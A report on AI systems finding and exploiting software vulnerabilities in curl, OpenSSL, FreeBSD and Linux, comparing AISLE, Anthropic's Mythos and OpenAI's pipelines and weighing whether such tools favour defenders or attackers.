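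Luna Tong of Anthropic, using OSS Scanner, reported the most dangerous flaw in the October release, CVE-2026-92392, on 15 September. When curl uploaded a file to a malicious server, it could keep using memory it had already freed. The server could fill that memory with its own data and, in the worst case, run code on the user's machine. Stenberg expects most attempts to cause only a crash, but curl rated the flaw High, a rating it had given only twice since 2021.

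AISLE says it analysed the full codebase in late August. The flaw was very probably already there, because the team confirmed it within two weeks of the 2 September release and curl's CVEs cover code that has already shipped. If so, AISLE's August search missed the most serious known flaw in curl while finding six minor ones. A count of CVEs doesn't show this, because a possible takeover of a machine and a mistake in handling cookies each count as one.

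The CVE count also depends on which bugs curl treats as vulnerabilities. By November the team had raised its standard for a Low rating and was treating more of the unlikely cases as ordinary bugs. OSS Scanner's 45 reports led to five CVEs, but might have led to more under the rules that applied to AISLE in August.

### The work that accurate reports create

Stenberg writes that slop was "practically gone" by spring, but accurate reports are harder to deal with because the maintainers cannot dismiss them quickly. In early June curl was receiving more than one a day. He apologised to contributors because security work had kept him from reviewing their changes (Stenberg, 2026, *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*). The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) and the posts published alongside it describe their relief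 at being able to work on new features again.

AISLE is part of this load, having sent most of the reports in the September queue. The length of AI tools' reports adds to the work, since they often run to hundreds of lines, although they now usually include a working demonstration, which used to be one of the hardest parts to produce. The tools also try strange combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. If one of these exposes a true vulnerability, curl can't ignore it, because the CVE system's rules allow another body to assign the identifier instead.

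Duplicate reports waste time too. In June a test of curl crashed inside OpenSSL's code, and Stenberg reported the crash privately in case it was a security problem. OpenSSL replied that it wasn't, and that someone from AISLE had already reported it. Fixes can also create more work, because after each curl release researchers give the new fixes to their AI tools and look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code.

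Tong's report was serious enough that curl cut its release cycle from eight weeks to six, so the team had less time to finish the other security fixes. By October Stenberg was describing the main maintainers as overloaded and close to their limit.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report Low and Medium flaws publicly, and keeps only High and Critical ones private. More volunteers can now help check the public reports and write fixes. But curl has given up coordinated disclosure for Low and Medium flaws, which Stenberg acknowledges gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. He says the project sees no way to avoid this.

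## Comparisons with other AI systems, and what they mean for attack and defence

Anthropic's Mythos found little in its single scan of curl, but its reputation comes from its results on other software. When Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, it presented flaws the model had found in several operating systems and attacks the model had built from them. Within two days, AISLE had published tests meant to show that small, cheap models could recognise some of the same flaws. If AISLE is right, neither defenders nor attackers need a restricted model to find serious flaws.

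### Small models on Mythos's flaws

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the faulty code behind two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to eight models, most of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Each model answered a single prompt without using tools or running the code.

All eight models found the first flaw, a buffer overflow in the open-source operating system FreeBSD. The smallest was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens, or word fragments. The second flaw had been in OpenBSD, a related system, for 27 years, and finding it takes careful reasoning about how arithmetic goes wrong with very large numbers. Only GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole problem. Kimi K2 identified part of it, while Qwen3 32B, which had judged the FreeBSD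 flaw correctly, said the OpenBSD code was safe.

A third test used a harmless Java program that looks vulnerable. This time GPT-OSS-20b gave the right answer, but GPT-OSS-120b and many larger commercial models did not. Fort concludes that no single model is best at security work, and that the system around the model matters more than the model.

The results support the first conclusion but give little support to the second, because Fort had already done the system's hardest job by picking out the code. Readers in an online discussion, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, objected that spotting a bug in a few isolated lines is much easier than finding it among a million. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the prompts contained hints about the type of bug. Fort acknowledges both limits and calls the scores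 an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided search. He argues that a well-designed system narrows the search before using the model, which may be true, but these tests did not include such a system.

Another critic, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and ran six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Three of the six models answered "vulnerable" in every run on both versions, so their perfect detection scores are little evidence that they can tell faulty code from repaired code.

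### From one function to a whole kernel

Fort answered more fully with nano-analyzer, the public scanner that briefs a small model on each file and then sorts the findings. In *System Over Model*, Fort ran it on the entire 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, three times with each of six models. It found the flaw in 13 of 18 attempts. On the repaired file, it wrongly reported the flaw in only one of 18.

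Three models took part in both experiments: the two GPT-OSS models and Qwen3 32B.

| | Isolated function, single prompt | Whole file, nano-analyzer |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw in faulty code | 9 of 9 runs | 6 of 9 runs |
| Wrongly reported it in repaired code | 4 of 9 runs | 1 of 9 runs |

The scanner made the models' reports much more reliable, but the models now missed the flaw a third of the time. The false-positive figure also leaves out false alarms about the rest of the file, because Fort counted only mistaken reports of this flaw.

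He then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, without telling the model where to look. The kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. After ten hours, automated sorting had left hundreds of candidates. AISLE used coding assistants to check the 30 to 40 highest-ranked and found that some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug and credited AISLE with the fix, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating a memory error that was about 26 years old.

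AISLE paid less than $100 in model fees for this scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs. That excludes staff time, and the coding assistants may have cost extra. AISLE read only the 40 top-ranked candidates, so it would have missed a correct finding ranked lower, and we can't tell whether the Mythos flaw would have ranked in the top 40.

Nano-analyzer did worse on OpenSSL. It reliably detected only a handful of the fifteen flaws that AISLE had found there by January 2026. Fort reports detailed results for the flaw the tool handled best, CVE-2025-11187, the missing length check in the handling of PKCS#12 files. The six models found it in 11 of 18 runs. Some of the other flaws were not found by any of the models, and Fort does not expect the tool to reproduce the full set.

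So small models in a simple scanner do not explain AISLE's record on OpenSSL. The company must have had better models, a better system, more expert help or a mix of these. Fort says AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, across its work on live software, but he does not say which ones found the OpenSSL flaws.

### The public tallies

Two months later, Fort made the broader claim in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE matches Mythos at finding flaws, though not at turning them into attacks. He counts three FreeBSD CVEs for each company and notes that AISLE found its three after Anthropic had finished searching. One of AISLE's three lets an attacker on the local network take over a machine, so the flaws it found were not all trivial.

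Fort's OpenSSL comparison is much weaker because his tally stops at April. He gives the score in that month's advisory as five to one in AISLE's favour. But he was writing after the US government cut off foreign access to Mythos in June, and by then OpenSSL had published its 9 June advisory, in which Anthropic led by seven credits to two.

Fort also cites a ranking from the Vulnerability Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, which tracks public CVEs attributed to AI agents and compares their finders in eight categories. He says AISLE came first in three: the total number of vulnerabilities, the variety of types, and coverage of the most dangerous types on a list kept by the non-profit MITRE. He says Anthropic came first in one and Google in another, but does not name the leaders of the remaining three. In a separate comment, Fort says that AISLE outranks Anthropic in four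 of the eight categories.

The ranking is useful because Berkeley has no obvious stake in AISLE's success. But it counts published results and does not test the systems under equal conditions. An organisation can rise in the ranking by searching more projects, spending more money or publishing sooner. Fort acknowledges that both companies may have unpublished findings. The ranking also changes as new results are published, so AISLE may not have kept its June position.

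### OpenAI's search of Linux

In October 2026, OpenAI took on a much larger target, the Linux kernel. *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a pipeline that found, validated and drafted patches for 948 flaws at a cost of $1.2 million. All were privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone with a limited account take full control of a machine. Exploiting CVE-2025-15467 in OpenSSL could take only a message from someone with no prior access.

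OpenAI's agents first chose about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the Linux kernel, to examine, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the agents then identified 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated virtual machines. They built 1,169 working exploits, covering 948 distinct flaws after OpenAI grouped the variants, at an average cost of $1,279 per flaw.

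These exploits worked on a standard Linux system with its usual protections switched on. OpenNET reports that only 21 of the 948 privilege-escalation exploits, about 2%, succeeded in the hardened setup that Google uses for a hacking competition. This suggests that removing features an attacker can reach protects a machine even from flaws nobody has found yet. Still, 21 is nearly as many as the 26 such exploits that competitors had demonstrated there in all of 2026.

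OpenNET writes that a person checked every exploit and patch, and Radar Digital writes that researchers review results before sending them to the maintainers. "Autonomous" therefore covers roughly the same steps in OpenAI's account as in AISLE's, from the scan to the draft patch. News reports differ on which OpenAI model was used. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) names GPT-6 Cyber, while OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber.

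The projects demonstrated quite different things:

| Project | Finding | Exploiting | Fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE on OpenSSL | 22 accepted flaws by August 2026 | Demonstrations for some flaws | Helped write 11 of the 22 released fixes |
| AISLE's small-model scan of FreeBSD | Several real bugs among hundreds of candidates | A demonstration of one memory error | At least one accepted fix |
| Mythos on FreeBSD | Three CVEs | A complete remote attack | FreeBSD has fixed the best-known flaw |
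| OpenAI on Linux | 1,724 reproduced flaws | Full control of the machine through 948 of them | 948 draft patches, 61 flaws fixed after ten days |

AISLE has better evidence than OpenAI that the flaws it finds get fixed, relative to the size of its search. OpenSSL's maintainers accepted and fixed all 22 flaws, whereas most of OpenAI's patches were still drafts. OpenAI has far better evidence on exploitation and on the cost of a search, which AISLE has never disclosed for OpenSSL.

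### The system or the model

AISLE argues in its post on the FreeBSD flaws that expensive models cannot match the thoroughness of a well-designed system. OpenAI's results are hard to reconcile with this claim. In July, OpenAI ran a similar search with GPT-5.6 Sol and exploited 166 flaws for $513,690. The October run cost about 2.4 times as much and found 5.7 times as many, which is more than twice as many flaws per dollar, even though Linux had received three more months of fixes.

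OpenAI attributes this to the stronger model. Changes to the pipeline between the two runs may explain some of the gain, but the model probably contributed more than a little. For its work on Linux, OpenAI also used separate agents to choose code, test candidates, build exploits and write patches, which is the kind of system that AISLE recommends. *Revelio*, from a team with its own AI bug-finder, treats the system and the model as equally important, and that fits the evidence better than AISLE's position.

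Fort has a stronger case when he separates finding flaws from exploiting them. He asked the small models he tested how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave plausible outlines. None of them found the step that had made Mythos's attack work, and nobody tested the alternatives they proposed. He argues that this gap matters little to defenders, who only need to find a flaw and fix it.

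But exploits also help defenders, because they prove that a flaw is real. Semgrep, which sells code scanners, makes this point in *Needles and haystacks* but warns that a tool that keeps only the flaws it can exploit will discard real ones. OpenAI's agents, for example, reproduced 1,724 flaws but gained full control through just over half of them. A filter that looked only for full control would have discarded the rest, including 291 that could leak information.

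### Do these tools favour defenders?

Fort compares flaws to loose bricks in a castle wall. Attackers often need to combine several flaws, so each one a defender fixes leaves attackers with fewer options.

How much this helps depends on how many flaws there are. If there are only a few, different searchers will keep finding the same ones, and each fix removes one that an attacker would probably have found. There are signs of this in OpenSSL, where six parties reported one flaw within seven weeks. Similarly, in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, the security firm Calif found a critical flaw with an OpenAI model, and a second firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and another, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Linux seems to have many more flaws. After months of intensive searching by many teams, OpenAI's agents still found 948 exploitable ones in a small part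 of the code. A defender could fix hundreds of these and an attacker would still have many left to use.

Defenders have time to prepare when the finder reports a vulnerability privately. AISLE gave OpenSSL 44 days to fix CVE-2025-15467 before it became public. In the PHP case, a coalition worked for two months and prepared protections before the disclosure. AISLE's draft patches also save maintainers some work, even when the maintainers rewrite them.

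Catching a flaw before release is better still, because no user has to install an update and no attacker finds a vulnerable copy. Fort says AISLE's analyzer now checks proposed changes to OpenSSL, and the company reports six flaws caught before release. This may be AISLE's most valuable contribution to the project, though none of it appears in the advisories.

Attackers can run the same searches. Nano-analyzer is free to download, and *Revelio* reports that a one-hour scan costing $300 finds several serious bugs. OpenAI's exploits cost $1,279 each, whereas hacking competitions pay between $20,000 and $70,000 for a comparable one, by OpenNET's figures. Attackers currently need a model as good as the one OpenAI used to produce exploits at that price, but they may have one soon. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* warns that agents can already conduct long attacks using open-weight models.

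Fort thinks that restricting models like Mythos mostly hurts the people who maintain software. His tests show that a restriction cannot stop attackers from using AI for basic flaw-finding, because models that anyone can download already do some of it. The tests do not show the same for building complex attacks, so a restriction may still give defenders more time against those.

Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of OpenSSL's code and see where the developers added the missing length check for CVE-2025-15467. Users then need to update before attackers exploit the flaw, but many cannot update OpenSSL themselves. If a manufacturer has built the library into a product, it must prepare its own update, which its customers must then install. OpenSSL's first advisory was incomplete, which made it harder for users to stay ahead of attackers,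 who could already read the repaired code.

AI has so far sped up the discovery of flaws much more than their repair. Radar Digital reports that ten days into OpenAI's Linux project, 61 of the flaws had fixes in the kernel, another 43 had patches in preparation and 299 were under public discussion. Some of that progress came from Linux developers working independently. Public discussion helps get a flaw fixed, but attackers can read it too. In *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, Tom's Hardware quotes maintainers who call themselves "completely overwhelmed", and curl's developers were similarly overwhelmed by October.

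Few of the flaws that AI systems have found and reported seem to have led to attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* covers a study by the security firm VulnCheck, which drew on Berkeley's data and on flaws reported through Anthropic's Mythos programme. The 1% figure is encouraging, but it covers only detected attacks in the first half of 2026. The sample is also limited to flaws that defenders found and reported, so it would miss those that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

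The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The warning was about AI-assisted attacks in general, not the flaws that AISLE found. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. For a flaw like CVE-2025-15467, good practice mostly means installing the update.
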